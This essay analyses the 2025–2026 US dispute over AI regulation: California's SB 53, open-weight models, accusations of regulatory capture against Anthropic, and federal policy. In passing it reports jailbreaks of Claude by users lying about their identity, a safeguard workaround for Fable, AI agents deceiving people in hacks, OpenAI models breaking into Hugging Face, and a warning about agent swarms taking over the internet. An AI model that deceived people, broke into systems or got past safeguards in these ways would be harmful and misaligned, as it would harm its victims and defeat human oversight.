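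Neither of them offered a figure, so someone who agrees with Ó hÉigeartaigh could support every open release so far or oppose the next one. Other researchers were trying to make releases safer. In November 2025, according to Transformer, a group of prominent researchers published a paper on the unsolved technical problems of managing the risks of open-weight models. They probably would not have spent time on this if they expected governments to ban those models.

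### SB 53 and CalCompute

SB 53 neither bans open-weight models nor requires a licence to release them. The same duties and size thresholds apply whether or not a developer publishes its weights. The law requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they protect their weights from theft, but this covers only "unreleased" weights, so its drafters evidently expected some companies to release theirs.

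In practice the law may even be less strict for open releases. Developers have to report serious incidents they discover, and a company that can't see how people use its model will discover fewer. Mowshowitz complained in *AI #179 Part 2* about a similar gap in a 2026 proposal to make developers build a kill switch into their models, with fines of around $20 million a day. Open-weight models can't have a kill switch, so the proposal in effect exempted them. Two years earlier, critics of SB 1047 had feared that a shutdown rule would make open models illegal.

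CalCompute, the public computing cluster that SB 53 provides for, would help university labs that can download open models but lack the computing power to do much with them. Running a large model takes a lot of expensive chips, and training a new one takes far more. Under the law, the cluster is meant to widen access to computing for research that benefits the public, preferably at the University of California. But it is still only a proposal, and the plan for it is due by 1 January 2027 if the state funds one. AI companies gave researchers software and models during SB 53's first year, while the plan for CalCompute was still pending.

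### Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic damaged its record on open research in June 2026. Two months earlier it had given its Mythos model only to selected companies, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a public version with extra safeguards. If a request seemed to touch on hacking, biology or chemistry, Anthropic switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user.

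Anthropic applied the same safeguard to distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. The Stimson Center explains that users got no notice in those cases. AI researchers were shocked and accused the company of misleading users and holding back open-source research. Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible on 11 June.

The secrecy was worse for researchers than the limits. Someone comparing Fable with other models could have recorded Opus 4.8's answers as Fable's and never found out. Hiding the switch had a plausible security purpose, since a company copying the model could use a warning to identify which answers to discard. But honest researchers also collect large numbers of outputs, and they couldn't tell when they had triggered the safeguard. The switch was hidden for only two days, so it probably spoiled few results, but the limits stayed in place.

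That month, *The Batch* ran a letter, *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, that criticised both Anthropic and the US government for restricting what others could do with frontier models. The complaint about Anthropic is fair, but the company's decision wasn't regulatory capture, because Anthropic was restricting its own product and no regulator was involved. It reversed part of the decision when customers objected. The episode shows why researchers want models that no company can alter without telling them.

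### The open letter of July 2026

The argument about open weights intensified after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and that critics including Sacks saw a risk of regulatory capture. OpenAI's warnings were mainly about distillation. Its spokesperson said China's progress was "not an argument against openness" and asked for a national framework, without explaining how it would work.

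On 24 July a group of technology companies replied with Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Jensen Huang of Nvidia promoted. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counted 235 companies among the signatories. They included Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI joined later. Goodfire, an interpretability research company, signed too. Many of the others had an obvious commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Microsoft rents out computers to run them, and startups save money by using them.

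The signatories admit that weights are "beyond the original developer's control" after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that closed models aren't safe by default either, because attackers can breach them and outsiders can't see when they fail. If everyone relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure. They want defenders to have models as capable as the attackers', and they ask lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions". They also defend distillation as a normal technique, while accepting that the law should address unlawful copying.

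Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Sacks, who had left his White House role by then, wrote that the company "won't stop until they kneecap open source", and the investor Bill Gurley said that open weights competed with Anthropic's economic strategy, as The Next Web reported. In August, Sacks and Amodei were still arguing about the company's motives.

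Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July, saying that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and calling models without dangerous abilities a public good. He opposed the proposed ban on Chinese models because criminals and hostile governments would ignore it. He wrote that the ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but that this had never been his goal. Anthropic would have been one of the protected companies, so his opposition is some evidence against the accusation. It is not very strong evidence, because nearly the whole industry had already opposed restrictions and Anthropic would have looked isolated if it had supported one.

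Amodei did want tighter control of chip sales to China, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but disagreed that they necessarily help defenders more than attackers. His example was a capable model that might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while a defence would take years even if everything went well. Both sides are guessing about this, and Amodei's proposal to test models before release is a sensible, if limited, way to find out.

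### Whether mandatory tests would amount to a ban

A test can apply the same rule to open and closed models and still be much harder for open ones to pass. Suppose regulators allow a release only if the model gives real help in fewer than 10 of 1,000 serious attempts to misuse it, and a model without safeguards helps in 200. If the developer keeps the model closed and its safeguards stop 97 percent of those 200, only 6 succeed and the model passes. The same model fails if the developer releases the weights and attackers remove the safeguards, because all 200 attempts then succeed.

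A rule like this would ban open releases above a certain level of ability without mentioning them. It would also be reasonable if the safeguards on closed models worked that well. The hackers of 2025 got past Claude's safeguards by lying about who they were, and Amazon found a way round Fable's within days of its release. If regulators accept a closed developer's own estimate of its safeguards, they will favour companies like Anthropic. They could avoid this by having independent testers attack closed models as hard as criminals would. Amodei also mentions research on modular training, by Anthropic and the company AE Studio, as a promising way to make open models safer. If it works, more open models could pass.

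*Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, an analysis by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also finds the concerns about hacking credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers.

LeCun's prediction that safety campaigners would have open models "regulated out of existence" had not come true by the summer of 2026. Open models were closer to the frontier than when he made it, and SB 53 still let developers release them. The models that the US government forced off the market for about two weeks in June, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, were closed. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports that he condemned that decision too, comparing it to a ban on the printing press, so he was defending a principle and not only his side of the industry.

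At the same trade fair in Paris he said that companies like Anthropic were "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal", according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. This goes well beyond Amodei's proposals. A weaker charge is better supported, that Anthropic wants rules that would probably be harder for the most capable open models to satisfy than for closed ones. Whether those rules would keep many models off the market depends on how strict regulators make them, which nobody had settled by August 2026, and on China, whose companies make the most capable open models. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to agree to it.

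## Whom the replies persuaded

Very few people in this dispute clearly changed their minds because of a reply. Some who took the safety groups' side had agreed with them from the start. Others moved after AI systems did something alarming, and might have moved just as far if nobody had answered Sacks. Clark's and Amodei's statements in October 2025 can't have persuaded Newsom to sign SB 53, because he had signed it in September. People rarely announce that an argument changed their minds, though, so the replies probably persuaded some people without anyone recording it.

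### Sacks, Baker and the August exchange

Sacks had heard the main replies by the end of October 2025, but he kept making the accusation. In March 2026 he conceded that Anthropic might be acting from ideology, but he still called the result regulatory capture. That was the closest he came to accepting the reply about sincerity. The quarrel started again in August 2026 on the All-In podcast, which he co-hosts.

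According to Kahn, the investor Gavin Baker said there that "multiple people I trust" had told him about a remark by Amodei. Amodei was supposedly so confident in AI and in his company's position that he thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Baker took this as a sign of a "maximalist" vision in which only Anthropic and the US government would decide who could use very powerful AI. Sacks called the idea "hubristic" and repeated the capture accusation. Baker also blamed Amodei for the public's low opinion of AI, which he thought was hurting AI companies and might make the US lose its lead.

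Anthropic's chief brand and communications officer, Sasha de Marigny, called the story "complete and utter nonsense". Baker then thanked Sholto, presumably the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, for "setting the record straight". But he said the "larger issue" was that serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the story and believed it, because it was "consistent with Dario's public messaging". The denial seems to have changed his mind about the quotation but hardly at all about Anthropic. His new position is difficult to refute because it now depends on how plausible the remark sounds rather than on whether Amodei made it. In 2025, Huang had made the same kind of guess about Amodei's beliefs.

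On 15 August Amodei, who seldom posts on X, answered Baker at length. He denied that the choice is between regulation that hands AI to a few companies and politicians and a policy of distributing it widely. He wrote that people in Silicon Valley treat regulation, regulatory capture and concentrated power as the same thing, while many people elsewhere see regulation as a limit on corporate power. He found both views too simple. He compared good institutions to a court, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protects vulnerable people much better than mob justice does. The comparison is a reasonable answer to someone who dislikes all regulation, but it is less useful against Sacks, who suspects that one of the regulated companies is writing the rules.

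Amodei said that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. As evidence, he said that SB 53 completely exempts companies below $500 million in revenue, repeating a mistake he had made in 2025. He added that SB 1047 had a lower threshold and that Anthropic had objected to it. That threshold, however, applied to training costs rather than revenue.

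Amodei's newer examples went beyond exemptions. Anthropic had been recommending a testing process to the White House and to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates models, with stricter tests for frontier models than for those behind them. He also cited the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which Anthropic wants applied so that it would slow the best models and leave everyone who is catching up alone. Amodei wrote that this "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs and helps challengers".

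He is right up to a point. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and a rule cuts its pace to a fraction r of its followers' pace. The followers draw level after

L / (1 − r)

months, so a six-month lead disappears in a year if the rule halves the leader's speed. But at that point the rule starts to apply to the followers as well. A challenger could catch up with Anthropic and then couldn't pull ahead by building something much better, which is often how newcomers displace incumbents. Amodei mentioned only the catching up.

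Sacks replied that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences. He wrote that models would wait in long queues for testing and approval, and that China would not accept the same constraints. Sacks summed up the disagreement by saying that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks's side thinks it is "too powerful to centralize". He also pointed out that Amodei had not directly addressed Baker's story. Amodei had come fairly close, writing that AI's tendency to concentrate economic power was very different from a future with only one or a few companies, but he didn't say whether he had made the remark.

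The argument about queues would be a reason to oppose such an agency even if nobody had captured it, because a queue delays Anthropic along with everyone else. By August 2026 Sacks was arguing against a more ambitious proposal than SB 53, and much of what Anthropic's defenders had said about that law no longer applied to his argument.

The proposal became even more ambitious four weeks later, on 12 September, when Amodei asked the leading companies to slow down together, accept outside scrutiny and work towards safety standards shared among democratic governments. He warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. Sacks replied the next day in a post quoted in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He told the companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence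 was "for you to agree not to build it". He also told them to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and for an approval process that would supersede product liability, and he questioned whether the evaluator METR was independent.

The problem with this advice is that antitrust law may forbid competitors from agreeing to hold back a product. Each company could stop on its own, but Amodei argued that one company stopping would not be enough. Still, "cartel" is a fairer word than "capture" was in 2025, because companies that jointly limit what they produce can usually charge more for it, whatever their reasons. The point about liability also has some basis, because federal approval of certain medical devices already shields their makers from many lawsuits. Whether approval of an AI model would do the same would depend on how Congress wrote the law.

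Sacks's theory of the motive had changed as well. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he now wrote that the companies should stop pretending to be "purely altruistic" when they faced "massive product-liability exposure" for any truly damaging cyberattack. Sacks had not accepted the warnings, but his new accusation depends on some of them being true, because a company that fears being sued over a cyberattack must think its product could cause one.

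Elon Musk appeared to move further. In October 2025, Nolan reported, he gave Sacks a one-word endorsement during the argument with Reid Hoffman. In September 2026, Garekar writes, Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement with the call to slow down, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it. Musk had backed SB 1047 in 2024, so he had never opposed safety rules as such. Altman's support was more surprising, since a year earlier his company's lawyers had been demanding Encode's messages about SB 53. But Garekar places it after a series of hacks in which AI agents had deceived people, and OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face in July. Those events would be enough to explain the change even if the replies had no effect.

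### Reporters, investors and columnists

Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, wrote on 17 October 2025 that people like Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it", a judgment he said he based on many years of weighing what companies tell him. He called Sacks's accusation "a convenient line" for accelerationists in the White House and for some of Anthropic's competitors. Amodei didn't publish the company's formal defence until four days later, so if anything persuaded Albergotti, it was Clark's essay and manner.

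He thought well of Clark but didn't adopt his fears. He cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines can do hard things well and still fail at easy ones, and thought in 2025 that AI would need human supervision for most tasks for the foreseeable future. He presented the dispute as a real philosophical disagreement about the technology. For a reader like this, the reply about sincerity achieves its purpose of moving the argument from motives to AI.

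Hoffman's defense of Anthropic, a year after he opposed SB 1047, is weak evidence that the replies persuaded him. His firm had invested in the company, and in the same post he praised Microsoft, Google and OpenAI for trying to deploy AI "thoughtfully, safely". He seems to have been defending responsible companies in general and criticizing labs whose bots "sometimes go full-fascist", rather than taking a position on state law. Sacks answered by calling him the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump. Neither man was trying to persuade the other, and readers who took sides out of political loyalty learned nothing about SB 53 from the exchange.

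Kahn, who edits *Fortune*'s AI coverage, sided with Amodei in August 2026. He agreed that Sacks was offering a false choice and repeated a quip by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell that a sandwich shop in San Francisco has to follow more rules than OpenAI or Anthropic. Kahn conceded that this was less true since California's law. The city has more than 3,000 restaurants despite those rules. He also doubted that regulation was the main reason the car industry is concentrated, and noted that China already has stricter laws than the United States on labelling AI-generated content.

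Restaurants show that regulation and competition can coexist, but they are an easy case. Someone can open one with a loan and a lease, and losing a few out of 3,000 matters little. Training a frontier model costs so much that only a handful of companies try, and losing one would matter a great deal, so cars are the better comparison. Kahn doesn't say that Amodei's post changed his view, and his column reads as if he already thought safety rules were normal.

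The accusation gained ground among columnists that autumn. On 14 September the conservative site Townhall ran Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). A week later Timothy Carney of the *Washington Examiner* argued that "capture" was too kind a word, because big business already had custody of the regulations "as the father" (Carney, 2026, *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*). His argument is wrong about SB 1047 and at most partly right about SB 53, but it fairly describes the proposals Anthropic itself published in 2026.

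In the same newspaper, Doescher (2026) gave a financial motive in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*. She argued that unless Anthropic's revenue keeps accelerating, the company needs AI to remain an "effective oligopoly". The sums involved have grown since 2025. Kahn's newsletter put Anthropic's revenue at an annual pace of $65 billion in August 2026, so a rule that protected even 1 percent of its sales would be worth $650 million a year. In 2025 the company's defenders could say that the law's effects were too small to be worth scheming for. That defence still works for SB 53, but a power to block releases could easily affect more than 1 percent of the market.

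Some people who want more regulation were also suspicious of Anthropic. Timothy Noah of *The New Republic*, a left-leaning magazine, called Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no rules, but he didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI (Noah, 2026, *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*). He objects to companies designing their own rules, and telling him that startups are exempt wouldn't address that. The best answer to him is the lobbying record, which Amodei has mostly left to others to explain.

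### Legislators and preemption

Newsom signed SB 53 before Sacks wrote his post, so its passage is little evidence of whether the replies persuaded anyone. He more likely accepted the bill, after vetoing SB 1047, because it imposed lighter duties and had the backing of a panel he had chosen himself than because it exempted startups. His stated objection to SB 1047 was its focus on the largest models, which SB 53 largely shares.

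Lawmakers added the revenue threshold to spare startups, a concern critics had raised first. This is the clearest case of legislators acting on either side's argument. Advocates could then cite the threshold in reply to the critics.

Governor Hochul of New York had more time to hear the exchange. She signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, two months after Sacks and Amodei had argued in public. By then, Republican leaders in Congress had failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. On 11 December, Trump had signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though such an order can't repeal a state's law. Hochul still signed the act, but the version she had agreed with the legislature's leaders was much milder than the one the legislature had passed, and it met the investors' objection about young labs. Federal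 pressure, industry lobbying and a wish to match California could each explain the difference.

The administration kept pressing the states in 2026. In April, Axios reported, as Platformer recounted, that Trump officials were urging Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop bills requiring AI companies to take safety and transparency measures. If the story about a left-wing safety lobby had convinced these lawmakers, the administration would have had less need to press them.

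Companies shifted too. Amodei wrote in August that six months earlier most of the industry had still wanted to preempt all state regulation, with no apparent federal approach to replace it. In July OpenAI endorsed a frontier safety bill in Massachusetts. Axios noted that the version Anthropic had endorsed weeks before was stricter, because it required independent tests every six months and public reports on the findings, and allowed the state attorney general to sue. OpenAI's preferred version had none of these provisions. A company that expects some law to pass has good reason to support the mildest one, so the endorsement doesn't show that OpenAI had come to see safety laws as harmless to competition.

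Congress had passed no general AI law by mid-September 2026. According to Garekar, leaders agreed that something should be done but had no firm plans, with the midterm elections less than two months away. Among members of Congress, Bernie Sanders moved closest to the safety movement. In February 2026 he visited Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at their research institute in Berkeley, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Sanders has spent his career attacking unaccountable billionaires, and he could support government restraints on AI companies without believing that their executives were sincere, even while agreeing with Sacks that the companies want too much power.

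### The primary in Manhattan

The RAISE Act became an issue in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who had sponsored it, was running and promised to regulate AI in Washington as well. Leading the Future, the super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, attacked him through a subsidiary called Think Big. It says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead. Groups partly funded by Anthropic then supported Bores, as did Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*).

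The figures below for AI money come from City & State (2026), which cites Politico's tally of the spending for Bores. The figure for Lasher comes from NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

| Spender | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, through Think Big | Against Bores | About $8 million |
| Anthropic-linked super PACs and a super PAC funded by Larsen | For Bores | About $18 million |
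| A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg | For Micah Lasher | $10 million |

Lasher won on 23 June. Jerrold Nadler, the retiring congressman, had endorsed him since 9 February, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D)*. The Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* gives a lower total for the AI groups, roughly $20 million, and cites AdImpact, which tracks political advertising, for the claim that this was the second most expensive House primary on record.

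The result is poor evidence of how voters viewed AI regulation. The AI money favoured Bores by more than two to one, and he still lost. Adding the $10 million spent for Lasher to the spending against Bores makes the two sides equal, at $18 million each. Voters also had eight candidates to choose from, and a popular incumbent had endorsed one of them. These figures do not separate people who thought the RAISE Act served Anthropic from people who liked Lasher or had never heard of the law.

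The effect on other politicians may be larger than the effect on voters. Bores warned during the campaign that the attacks would deter state legislators and members of Congress from reining in the industry. NOTUS counts the race among Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election, and the network reportedly had $50 million in cash at its last filing. A legislator who thinks the capture accusation is false may still avoid an AI bill for fear of facing $8 million in hostile advertising.

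In *The Devil You Know*, written in October 2025, Anton Leicht compared Leading the Future with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake intimidated politicians easily because few of them, and few voters, felt strongly about cryptocurrency, so they had little to lose by giving in. Leicht expected Leading the Future to have a harder time because voters would care about AI, candidates could present themselves as targets of big tech, and other donors might spend against the super PAC. Other donors did spend against it, and Bores did become nationally known as its target, but that wasn't enough.

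That money also weakened one of the replies. In 2025 Anthropic's defenders could compare the investors' $100 million with the small sums behind SB 53 and suggest that the investors were the ones trying to buy policy. By June 2026 political groups with money from Anthropic were outspending Leading the Future in support of the man who wrote the RAISE Act, one of the disputed laws. This spending doesn't show that Anthropic wrote the act or that the act serves the company. But for people who already believed that the company and the legislation served the same interest, it was better evidence than anything Sacks had offered in October 2025.

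### The public

Americans had a poor opinion of AI in 2026. Transformer reported an NBC News poll in which AI had lower net favorability among voters than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. The poll measured feelings about AI, not whether the replies worked. Someone who distrusts AI companies might support SB 53 because it restrains them, or suspect it because one of them endorsed it.

In the poll closest to the subject, from 2024, most Californians favoured SB 1047. People therefore supported a stricter law before anyone answered Sacks, so the replies aren't needed to explain later support for milder laws. No published survey seems to have tested the capture accusation itself. A pollster could easily do so by describing SB 53 to three random groups, adding Sacks's accusation for one of them, and adding both the accusation and the reply about thresholds for another. With 1,000 people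 in each group and support near half, a gap of more than about 4.4 percentage points between two groups would be unlikely to arise by chance.

Most people probably never followed the argument. Existential risk ranked low in every demographic group in Seismic's survey. Akshyae Singh, who runs a programme for people who make videos about AI safety, told Transformer that outside Silicon Valley and Washington the usual response to the movement is "Who are you guys?" Several groups that do know the movement distrust it. A former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil".

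Some safety researchers understand the distrust well. In a survey from about 2024, 17 prominent people in the field answered questions about its mistakes. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, said that outsiders struggle to know how far to trust stated motives when these "tend to lead to the same outcomes as deliberate power-seeking". This is a better objection to the reply about sincerity than most of what Sacks wrote. Ngo doesn't think his colleagues are lying, but he recognizes that a stranger can't see their intentions and can see that they have ended up running some of the most powerful companies in the world.

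Amodei came to a similar conclusion in August, in his answer to Baker. He called the public's view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and said that ordinary people always suspect the industry of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He denied that his warnings had caused this and thought an advertising campaign would make no difference (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). He wrote that what would work "is actually curing cancer", and that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they hadn't yet delivered on their big promises. If he is right about the distrust, AI companies' statements about their good intentions, including his own of October 2025, were unlikely to change many minds.

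Ma also noted that Amodei had recently softened his prediction that AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public. Four weeks later, with Anthropic's share sale still ahead, Amodei issued his most alarming warning yet, which makes it less likely that he tones down his warnings to suit investors.

### The White House and Mythos

In the spring of 2026, the Trump administration moved a long way toward what safety advocates wanted. On his first day back in office, Trump had revoked President Biden's order requiring companies to test powerful models and share the results with the government before release. In early May 2026, according to *New York Times* reporting cited by Platformer, his officials were discussing a working group on oversight and a formal government review of new models. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government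 early access. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would do the reviews. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it and said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

Platformer's columnist, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, attributed the change to Mythos. The government saw the model's hacking skills as a risk to national security, and the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120. The National Security Agency was using the model to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products, so officials could watch it find flaws for themselves, whereas Clark had asked readers of his essay to believe that the danger was real.

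Anthropic had warned that models like this were coming, and in one sense it had been right. But the same officials showed no sign of trusting the company more. They were in court defending their decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon put its models to "all lawful use". Fortune (2026) quoted some of their insults. Trump called the company's people "leftwing nut jobs". Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called Amodei a liar with a "God-complex", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called him "an ideological lunatic" at a hearing in April. The officials had accepted that one of the dangers was real, but not that Anthropic was acting in good faith.

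The new policy was also weaker than it first sounded. An executive order on 2 June let companies decide whether the government would review their models, as Garekar explains. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, still saw a "more cautious, custodial stance" in the order and a national security memorandum issued four days later. When the administration took Fable and Mythos off the market later that month, it had to rely on export control law because there was no federal AI safety law. In August Amodei said he was "very supportive" of the administration's reported approach of testing frontier models before release and open-weight models as they approached the frontier.

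Trump himself then argued the opposite. After Amodei's September essay, he conceded that some regulation was necessary but gave no details, and he blamed "negative forces" for the warnings (PBS News, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). He told a conference audience by phone that the danger was "a hoax".

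Trump's reasoning contradicted Sacks's. Trump asked when anyone had seen the leaders of an industry call for rules that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", while Sacks complained that the rules would make those leaders richer. Trump's question is close to the argument from costly signals that Anthropic's defenders had used in 2025, except that he took the strangeness of the request as a reason to dismiss it.

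On 29 September he hosted several AI executives, including Amodei and Musk, for lunch at the White House and said that the industry's leaders "have to self-police" (Kinnard, 2026, *'We can't stifle it'*). Sacks had recommended much the same thing two weeks earlier. Amodei tried again on 30 November with a public letter to the federal government that set out five areas of safety regulation and listed measures Anthropic had already adopted voluntarily. Terry (2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*) wrote that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". That was about right for Washington, but it overlooks the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who had supported a slowdown in September.
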